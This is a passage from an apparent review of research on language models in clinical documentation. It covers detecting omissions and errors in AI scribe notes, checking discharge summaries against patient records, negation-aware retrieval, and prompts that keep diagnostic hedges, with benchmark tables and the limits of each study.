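Both detectors caught more omissions in scribe notes than in benchmark notes, but their false-alarm rates rose seven- or eightfold. Each benchmark note had one fact deliberately removed, while scribe notes tend to leave out facts throughout. Some of the false alarms may be real omissions, because the audit's reviewers were strict about what counted as an omission and cleared many notes that reviewers with a looser definition would have criticised.

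A new cutoff brought the single prompt's false alarms back to 5.2%, but detection fell to 32.2%, slightly below the benchmark rate. The team didn't make the equivalent adjustment to the pipeline. A hospital would therefore need people to check a sample of its own notes before using those notes to choose the cutoff.

The pipeline also identifies the missing fact, so a doctor can go straight to the allergy list and add clindamycin, while the single prompt gives only a score below 10, so the doctor has to reread the whole note. In the test on scribe notes, the pipeline flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a verified omission, and in 34 of them it identified the fact the audit had found missing. But it costs about 45 cents per note, compared with 5 cents for each run of the single prompt.

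The pipeline's severity grades are less dependable. A physician on the team reviewed ten facts that had triggered flags and at first considered only one critical. After seeing more context, the physician considered six critical.

A clinic that used the pipeline would also need an ordinary judge to catch fabricated sentences, because they remove nothing from the list of facts. The pipeline scored only 0.66 on added or altered content. The single prompt scored 0.98, so it could check for both omissions and added or altered content.

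### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

Both detectors fail when a fact is missing from its proper place but appears somewhere else. Suppose a doctor finds Murphy's sign, pain on breathing in that suggests an inflamed gallbladder. A complete note might record it under "Examination" and also under "Impression" as the reason for the diagnosis. If a scribe leaves out the examination entry, the examination looks normal, but a judge that searches the whole note will still find the sign and miss the omission.

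The benchmark has 57 omissions of this kind. The pipeline flagged none, and the single prompt flagged four (7%), which is about its false-alarm rate. The single prompt flagged 53% of the omissions in which the fact had disappeared completely.

It is debatable whether the detectors are wrong here, since anyone who reads the whole note can still find the fact. But many readers don't read the whole note, and in 55 of the 61 such pairs that the team built, the surviving mention was under a different heading, where someone who checks only one section would miss it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately but haven't yet tried it. That check would need rules about which facts belong in which section, or notes would have to repeat everything.

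### Finding errors without a transcript

Many notes have no recording to compare them with. In those notes, a second model can look only for statements that don't make medical sense, such as a treatment that doesn't fit the diagnosis.

*MEDEC* (2024) was the first public benchmark for detecting and correcting errors in clinical text, according to its multilingual successor, *MedErrBench* (2026). *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, describes MEDEC as 3,848 clinical texts with five types of error: diagnosis, management, treatment, drug therapy and the organism causing an infection. A model has to decide whether a text contains an error, find the sentence with the error and correct it. Models that were recent at the time did well, but doctors did better.

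All of MEDEC's errors replace one statement with another, so the benchmark can't test whether a model catches omissions. Fox and colleagues used 300 of its texts to check their results, and their best ordinary judge scored 0.83 at ranking the flawed version below the corrected one. Physicians had labelled those errors independently, which makes the high scores for altered content more believable.

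Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, examined whether the usual scores on such tests are informative. They ran 15 open models on 680 pairs of notes in English, Chinese and Japanese, including pairs from MEDEC and MedErrBench. The notes in most pairs differ by one sentence. Each model assessed each note separately and got credit for a pair only if it flagged the flawed note and cleared the correct one. The table shows six of the 15 models.

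| Model | Flawed notes flagged | Correct notes cleared | Both notes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 69.4% | 51.4% | 28.0% |
| UltraMedical 70B | 47.0% | 73.5% | 25.7% |
| MedGemma 27B | 61.2% | 56.0% | 23.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.6% | 51.4% | 20.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.2% | 21.0% | 10.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.2% | 7.2% | 4.6% |

Tossing a coin for each note would get both notes in a pair right 25% of the time, and 13 of the 15 models did worse. The comparison is a little harsh because coin tosses are independent, while a model tends to give the same answer to two nearly identical notes, which never earns credit. If such ties earned half credit, as they do in the benchmark by Fox and colleagues, Qwen 3 32B would score about 0.60 and Gemma 3 4B about 0.51. The better models therefore have a limited ability to tell the notes apart.

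The usual F1 score does not show this. If half the notes contain an error, a model that flags every note has 100% recall and 50% precision, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 67%, even though it never gets both notes in a pair right. On the MEDEC pairs, the three models with the highest F1 scores had the three lowest scores for getting both notes right, so a hospital that chose a checker by F1 could easily pick the worst one.

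Asking the models to prefer "no error" when unsure changed how often they flagged errors, but at least 13 of them still did worse than a coin flip. Flagging rates also varied with language. Qwen 3 8B flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese ones.

The models often found the erroneous statement even when they also flagged the corrected note. Zhang and Beheshti examined the MEDEC pairs in which a model had flagged both the flawed note and its corrected version. In 70% of these pairs on average, the model cited the erroneous statement as its evidence in the flawed note. In 38%, it also flagged the corrected statement in the other note. The models seem to have more difficulty judging the statement than finding it.

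These results are weak evidence of how the leading models of 2026 perform. The largest model in the main comparison has 70 billion parameters, and none of the models in it were given examples or trained for the task. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, got both notes right in 42.3% of the MEDEC pairs, while the best open model did so in 24.3%. Zhang and Beheshti work at the University of Delaware and had public research funding.

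### Checking a draft against the patient's record

A discharge summary covers days or weeks of care, so its source is the patient's record. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford system that checks these summaries. The system splits the text into short statements, searches the record for related facts (up to 50 per statement in the best versions), and has Llama 3.1 70B label each statement "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed".

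In one example, a summary said a patient had needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. The record showed that doctors had inserted the tube for a procedure, and VeriFact marked the statement as not supported. A judge that only assessed medical plausibility would probably have accepted it.

VeriFact's labels on AI-written summaries matched the clinicians' combined verdict up to 92.7% of the time in the first version of the study. HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) gives the final figure as 93.2%, compared with at most 88.5% agreement between individual clinicians. However, the record supported most of the statements, so a checker could score well without being good at finding errors. Where at least one clinician had labelled a short statement in an AI summary "not supported", the clinicians agreed with one another only 34%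 of the time, so their combined verdict is least reliable for the statements that matter most in testing whether VeriFact catches errors.

Splitting the text into separate claims can also misapply a negation. One summary listed several tests, including a chest X-ray and a heart ultrasound, and then said they showed no evidence of three conditions. VeriFact turned this into a claim that the heart ultrasound showed no evidence of orbital cellulitis, an infection around the eye that a heart ultrasound can't detect.

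Doubt causes a similar problem. VeriFact couldn't check nearly 20% of the sentences in clinicians' own summaries because they were incomplete or vague, or expressed a plan or a question. Having a model rewrite them as simple claims reduced that share to 0.4%, but a rewrite that turns a clinician's question into a claim could remove the uncertainty before the check begins.

The dataset is now more useful for comparing judges. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) provides 13,070 labelled statements about 100 patients, with verdicts from several newer open models, including Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. Chung and colleagues declare no conflicts of interest.

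VeriFact can't detect omissions, and it treats everything in the record as true. If a clinician signs a note in which "null demyelination" has become "demyelination", VeriFact could later find that note and mark the false diagnosis as supported. It would label a symptom "not addressed" if the patient first mentioned it at the current visit, so a scribe's draft also needs to be checked against the transcript.

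## Do assertion labels, training or prompting reduce the errors?

Labels, extra training and better prompts can reduce these errors, but no remedy tested so far comes close to eliminating them, and some cause new ones. For example, telling three models from 2025 to preserve uncertainty raised the share of conditions summarized with their original certainty from about 44% to 60%. Adding assertion labels to a record search improved the answers overall only when the software also adapted the search to the type of question.

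### Why a search for chest pain finds "denies chest pain"

A patient's record can run to hundreds of pages, so many systems search it first and give the language model only the passages that best match the question. The simplest searches rank a passage higher if it shares more words with the question, and they give rare words more weight than common ones. "Patient denies chest pain" therefore ranks about as high as "patient has chest pain" for the question "Has this patient had chest pain?"

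Retrieving a denial does no harm if the model sees the whole sentence, because a denial can answer the question. But a record may contain dozens of routine denials of chest pain and only one visit for it, so the denials can fill the search results and leave out that visit. The risk is greater in systems that discard assertion labels.

Dense retrieval, which searches by embeddings, doesn't solve the problem. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025), the embedding model MPNet scored "Global warming is a hoax" as more similar to "Global warming is real" (0.81) than "There is no doubt that global warming is real" was (0.78). Embedding models learn from the words around a phrase, and a statement and its opposite tend to appear in similar contexts.

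### Matching the search to the question

Stinard designed ClinicalBench to test EpiKG, a search system that keeps the qualifiers. EpiKG stores a patient's facts as a knowledge graph, a network in which one link might connect the patient to pneumonia. Each link carries one of seven assertion labels, the relevant dates, and a tag for past, current or future. A program assigns the labels using 122 trigger patterns, an approach similar to ConText's.

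EpiKG then chooses how to search according to the question:

- For the patient's current state, it keeps facts tagged as current or with no end date.
- For the patient's history, it looks for past facts. It also treats a condition as resolved if an earlier admission mentions it and the latest one doesn't.
- For changes, it compares admissions and lists the differences.
- For anything else, it runs a general search.

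One test question concerned a patient's past conditions. With labels but no routing by question type, the search returned an outdated link that marked gallstones as present, and the model answered wrongly. With routing, EpiKG identified the gallstones as resolved, and the model answered correctly. But the rule for resolved conditions is risky because it treats the lack of any mention of a condition as evidence that the patient no longer has it. It could mark lifelong epilepsy as resolved just because nobody mentioned it during a hospital stay for a broken hip.

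### What ClinicalBench found

ClinicalBench has 400 questions about 43 patients from MIMIC-IV, a research collection of records from a Boston hospital. Half test negation and related qualifiers, and half test timing. The table shows Claude Opus 4.6's scores with different kinds of help. A program scored the answers by looking for keywords.

| What the model received | Correct |
|---|---|
| No patient record | 21.8% |
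| Passages from a word search | 52.0% |
| Passages from dense retrieval | 50.8% |
| Passages and graph, no labels | 50.0% |
| Passages and graph, with labels | 46.2% |
| Labels, with routing by keywords in the question | 60.2% |
| Labels, with perfect routing | 68.5% |
| All the notes | 59.2% |

Adding labels without routing lowered the average score by 3.8 points, a difference that could be due to chance. But the effect varied widely by type of question. Labels raised accuracy by 22.7 points on negation and 15 points on uncertainty, but lowered it by 30 points on history and 45 points on the order of events. A label such as "present" helps a model decide whether the patient has a disease, but it can mislead if the note is two years old. Routing removes facts from the wrong period before they reach the model.

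In the main published result, two outside physicians both accepted the model's answers to 23 of 50 questions with EpiKG and 12 without it, a gain of 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5 to 32). They didn't know how the model had produced each answer. However, the model without EpiKG had no patient record at all. Much of the gain probably comes from having any record to read, since an ordinary word search alone added 30 points in the keyword-scored test.

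In the more informative comparison, with dense retrieval, EpiKG with keyword routing scored 8.8 points higher on 362 questions. But the scoring program often didn't check whether an answer affirmed or denied a condition, and its scores matched a physician's on only 54% of the answers in an audit. Giving the model all the notes worked almost as well as keyword routing. EpiKG's advantage over the full notes was clearest on questions about the patient's current state, where it scored 70% and the full notes scored 18%, but that 70% depended on perfect routing, which requires someone to classify each question correctly in advance.

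With perfect routing, all six models tested scored 20 to 43 points higher with EpiKG than with no record. Stinard also compared EpiKG plus all the notes with the discharge summary alone, which is closer to what a busy doctor might read. Opus 4.6 scored 57.5% with the summary and 70.0% with EpiKG and the notes, but GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, rose only from 60.4% to 62.1%.

Stinard openly reports several weaknesses in this evidence:

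- Stinard built EpiKG, designed the test and produced the first reference answers, and has founded a start-up that is exploring products based on the system.
- A physician audit found 56% of the reference answers defective. The labelling program had read "history of CHF" (congestive heart failure) as a resolved condition, whereas doctors usually mean a chronic one.
- The 50-question comparison became the main result only in April 2026, after reviewers objected to Stinard's multiple roles. Stinard already had the data and had reported the result as a secondary one.
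- One of the two outside physicians, a resident, was the only rater with no earlier connection to Stinard. The resident accepted 32 of the 50 answers without EpiKG and 33 with it.

The resident's ratings don't rule out a benefit from EpiKG. They covered so few questions that a real gain of about 22 points could have gone undetected, and the resident may have been lenient, having accepted 64% of answers written without a patient record. The defective reference answers matter more for the 362-question comparison, because the keyword program relied on them.

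### Training models on negation

Training an embedding model on negation can make it much better at telling opposites apart. Truong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write four negated and two hedged versions of each of about 31,000 sentences. They then trained MPNet to move the hedged versions closer to the original sentence and the negated versions further away.

After training, the similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39. MPNet's score rose from 8.1% to 40.6% on NevIR, a test that requires matching each of two contrasting questions to the right one of two contrasting documents, where guessing would give 25%. But its score on a set of general search tests fell from 43.1 to 35.8. A hospital that adopted such a model could retrieve fewer notes that rule out the condition being searched for, but miss more of the relevant ones.

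Sahoo and colleagues found the same trade-off in biomedical literature. Filtering the results of an embedding search helped them find passages that contradicted a claim but made them miss more passages that supported it.

The training by Truong and colleagues also has a drawback for clinical use. It deliberately places "I will probably go" near "I will go", so it wouldn't teach a search to separate suspected pneumonia from confirmed pneumonia. The training data for *NAST*, a method of training models that read medical images, excludes every uncertain finding. It contains about a million pairs of images and sentences, including false versions that change one detail, such as "left" to "right" or "present" to "absent". *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports that training improved an image search on negated descriptions but made it slightly worse on ordinary ones.

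Training works best when the task is only to assign a label, as with the small models that matched GPT-5.3 Chat on radiology reports. Even on labelling tasks, the models that Kocaman and colleagues trained still did poorly on the label "possible". Switching off attention heads also reduced negation errors in some open models, but a hospital can't do that to a commercial model it uses over the internet.

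### Step-by-step reasoning

Asking a model to reason step by step, a common way to improve its answers, often makes them worse on clinical text. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages. The tasks come from *BRIDGE* (2025), a collection that includes a task of deciding whether a sentence affirms or negates a condition. They prompted each model both for the answer alone and for step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

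With reasoning, 82 of the 95 models (86.3%) scored lower on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.6 points, DeepSeek-R1 lost 2.1 and GPT-4o lost 3.5. Of the 13 models that improved, ten gained less than a point.

Weaker models lost more accuracy when they reasoned before answering. Wu and colleagues conclude that writing reliable reasoning is itself difficult, and their other results fit this explanation. The loss grew with the length of the reasoning, even compared with direct answers to the same questions, and shrank when the reasoning mentioned more of the medical concepts in the note. A stronger model may therefore lose less because it stays closer to the text, while a weaker one has more chances to make a mistake and build on it. Incorrect reasoning also contained more numbers and abbreviations, such as "plt" for platelet count. These are correlations, so they don't prove that shortening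 the reasoning would make a model more accurate.

The result seems to conflict with the test of incomplete patient descriptions, in which reasoning removed most of GPT-5.5's errors, but the tasks are different. Deciding whether an unknown stroke history could push a score over a threshold takes several steps, while finding "denies" in a sentence takes hardly any. GPT-5.5 is also newer than the models that Wu and colleagues tested. Stronger models lost less, so the loss may be smaller or absent in the leading models of 2026. The published averages don't show the effect on negation alone.

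### Detailed instructions for discharge letters

A more specific prompt can help, but the most dramatic result probably overstates the benefit. In *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Alqahtani, Al-Barakati and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Mistral NeMo, an open 12-billion-parameter model, to turn hospital discharge summaries into instructions for patients. During training and use, one copy received a 21-word prompt and the other received a 587-word prompt that covered topics including the reason for admission, medication changes, follow-up appointments and warning signs.

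Two consultant physicians, who didn't know which model had written each text, divided 40 pairs of outputs between them.

| Rating | 21-word prompt | 587-word prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3 | 16 |
| Safe after minor changes | 3 | 22 |
| Not safe | 34 | 2 |

One patient's physician had changed several drugs, including replacing atenolol with metoprolol. The model with the short prompt left out all the medication changes. The model with the long prompt included metoprolol and the blood thinners, but left out the instruction to stop atenolol. Both atenolol and metoprolol slow the heart, so taking them together could harm the patient. For a patient with vertigo, the model with the long prompt added Valium, which wasn't in the physician's instructions.

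The model with the short prompt seems to have learned little from its training. All its outputs contained "###" heading marks, but none of the physicians' texts did. It scored 8.6% on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording and word order with those texts, while a much smaller Llama model without this training scored 12.8%. A failed training run could explain much of the difference in safety. The rating rules also required explicit warning signs, and only the long prompt included an instruction to provide them.

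Alqahtani and colleagues changed only the prompt and found small gains. GPT-4's ROUGE-L score rose from 13.1% to 16.9% with the detailed prompt, and the small Llama model's score didn't change. ROUGE-L measures overlap with a physician's wording, which is a poor measure of safety, but these figures give no reason to expect a longer prompt alone to reduce unsafe instructions from 34 to 2.

Developers of AI scribes also report gains from better prompts. Asgari and colleagues found that refining prompts and procedures reduced major errors below the rates earlier studies reported for human note-takers. Each experiment used only 25 notes, so the best version may have looked better partly by chance. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* found that tailored prompts improved notes, but that the same prompt had different effects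 on different models. A hospital that changes its model therefore needs to test its prompts again.

General warnings help somewhat. Medical Economics (2025) describes a test in which researchers planted a made-up detail in medical questions and counted how often models treated it as real. By the researchers' own averages, a safety reminder in the prompt cut these errors from 66% to 44%, a reduction of a third, though the article reports it as nearly half. Lowering the temperature, a setting that makes a model's wording less random, had no real effect.

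### Instructions to keep the hedges

*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) is the most direct test of whether models turn uncertain statements into definite ones. A rule-based program marked 9,184 statements in 1,200 hospital documents. Each statement consisted of a condition and a phrase such as "likely", "cannot exclude" or "no evidence of". Three models then summarised each document for another clinician and rewrote it for the patient. They did each task once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that told them to preserve uncertain statements and add no new diagnoses.

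The table covers only the conditions the models mentioned. "Kept" means the degree of certainty stayed the same, and "made definite" means the model dropped the qualifying phrase.

| Model and task | Kept, plain | Kept, reminder | Made definite, plain | Made definite, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, summary | 45.6% | 62.5% | 38.1% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, summary | 43.3% | 62.5% | 41.9% | 24.6% |
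| gpt-oss-120b, summary | 44.4% | 56.2% | 37.9% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, patient version | 39.0% | 46.1% | 42.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, patient version | 33.6% | 43.4% | 45.0% | 40.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, patient version | 37.8% | 47.7% | 42.8% | 34.4% |

The reminder helped every model, but less in the texts for patients, who are the least able to notice that a diagnosis was only a possibility. It also made the models mention more conditions, which offset part of the gain. The share of all source statements that Claude Haiku 4.5 made definite in its summaries fell only from 23% to 17%.

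Models can often recognise a hedge that they fail to keep. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash how certain a statement was, it chose the correct level out of five 78% of the time. The researchers suggest that models favour brevity and fluency over preserving doubt, which would explain why a reminder helps.

The true rate of hardening is probably lower than the rate in the table. About a third of the statements were plain negations, and Du and colleagues don't score these separately from hedges. Automatic scoring may also count a hedge as lost when a model has only reworded it. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the marked statements and judged 82% correct.

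*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* used a different method and found that models turned uncertain diagnoses into confirmed ones far less often. The researchers added one unsupported "possible" diagnosis to each patient's record and had models summarise the hospital stay. At most 0.6% of the summaries presented the diagnosis as confirmed.

That experiment also shows a limit of preserving hedges. Gemma 4 26B repeated the unsupported diagnosis in 25% of summaries when the disease often occurs alongside the patient's main illness, and in 16% when it rarely does. A clinician reviewed 24 cases and judged 14 of the added diagnoses unsupported. The model had repeated seven of those, and the clinician thought five would probably lead to needless tests or a change in treatment. An instruction to preserve hedges can't prevent this error, because the mistake is already in the record and the summary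 repeats it faithfully.

### Writing "not documented"

Some models mark missing information with entries such as "Past medical history: Not documented". Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, found that training can prevent this. They gave the same prompts to GPT-4.1 and to a small Gemma 3 model they had trained on 9,250 synthetic consultations and notes. GPT-4.1 wrote an average of 3.44 such entries per note, and the small model wrote none.

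The small model also used the section headings from its training notes in all 250 test notes, although the prompt specified different ones. A hospital that trains its own model should include "not documented" in the training notes, because adding it to the prompt later may not work.

GPT-4.1's final notes contained one critical unsupported statement and the small model's contained 13, but the models differ in many other ways, so these results don't show that the entries prevent fabrications. Fatehi and colleagues regard the entries mainly as extra text that raises a note's score for completeness. Their concern is fair if every note lists a dozen empty headings, but "Allergies: Not documented" can prevent the dangerous assumption that the patient has none.

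The same team also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check each of the small model's drafts and send back objections for the model to address. The share of notes that passed rose from 26.8% with no revision to 83.2% after up to four revisions, and critical unsupported statements fell from 26 to 6. Claude also decided which notes passed, so these figures may overstate the improvement.

The passing rule also has a gap. It treats unsupported negative findings as normal in clinical notes and counts them against a note only if the judge considers them critical, so an invented "denies fever" could pass.

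Forms with fixed fields make it easier to record that something is missing. *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data* describes a system that fills in such a form from breast cancer reports and can mark a field as not mentioned. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system filled in a field that should have stayed empty in 21 of 864 test cases, usually because the report's wording was vague. The reports were synthetic and followed a standard layout, so ordinary notes would probably cause more errors.

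A template can also specify what to look for. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, a model answers a fixed set of questions about heart failure and links key details to their source. In a pilot, physicians who relied on these summaries often reviewed charts faster without losing accuracy. Where the record has no answer, a scribe could ask the clinician. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) gives a prompt for generating the single most useful follow-up question, or none if the draft is adequate.

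### What happens in live care

Most of these tests used stored or synthetic records, and several used collections from the same Boston hospital. One exception is a tool for primary care in Nairobi, described in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). It checks clinicians' notes for missing history and examination findings while the patient is still being assessed, usually before there are any test results.

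The tool's prompt limits needless warnings with rules about which missing details would change the patient's care. A note on an ordinary headache doesn't have to mention neck stiffness, but a note on a severe headache with fever does, because the combination can indicate meningitis. A missing sexual history doesn't trigger the most serious alert for a mild sore throat. Clinical experts need to write such rules for each complaint.

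Evidence from real clinics shows a need for better hedging more clearly than it shows how to achieve it. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared AI scribes' drafts with the final notes clinicians saved. In the passages they rewrote, clinicians added hedges more often than they removed them. The drafts may have sounded too certain, or the clinicians may have wanted to protect themselves in case a diagnosis was wrong. A trial that gave some clinicians a scribe prompted to preserve hedges could test whether those clinicians made fewer corrections.
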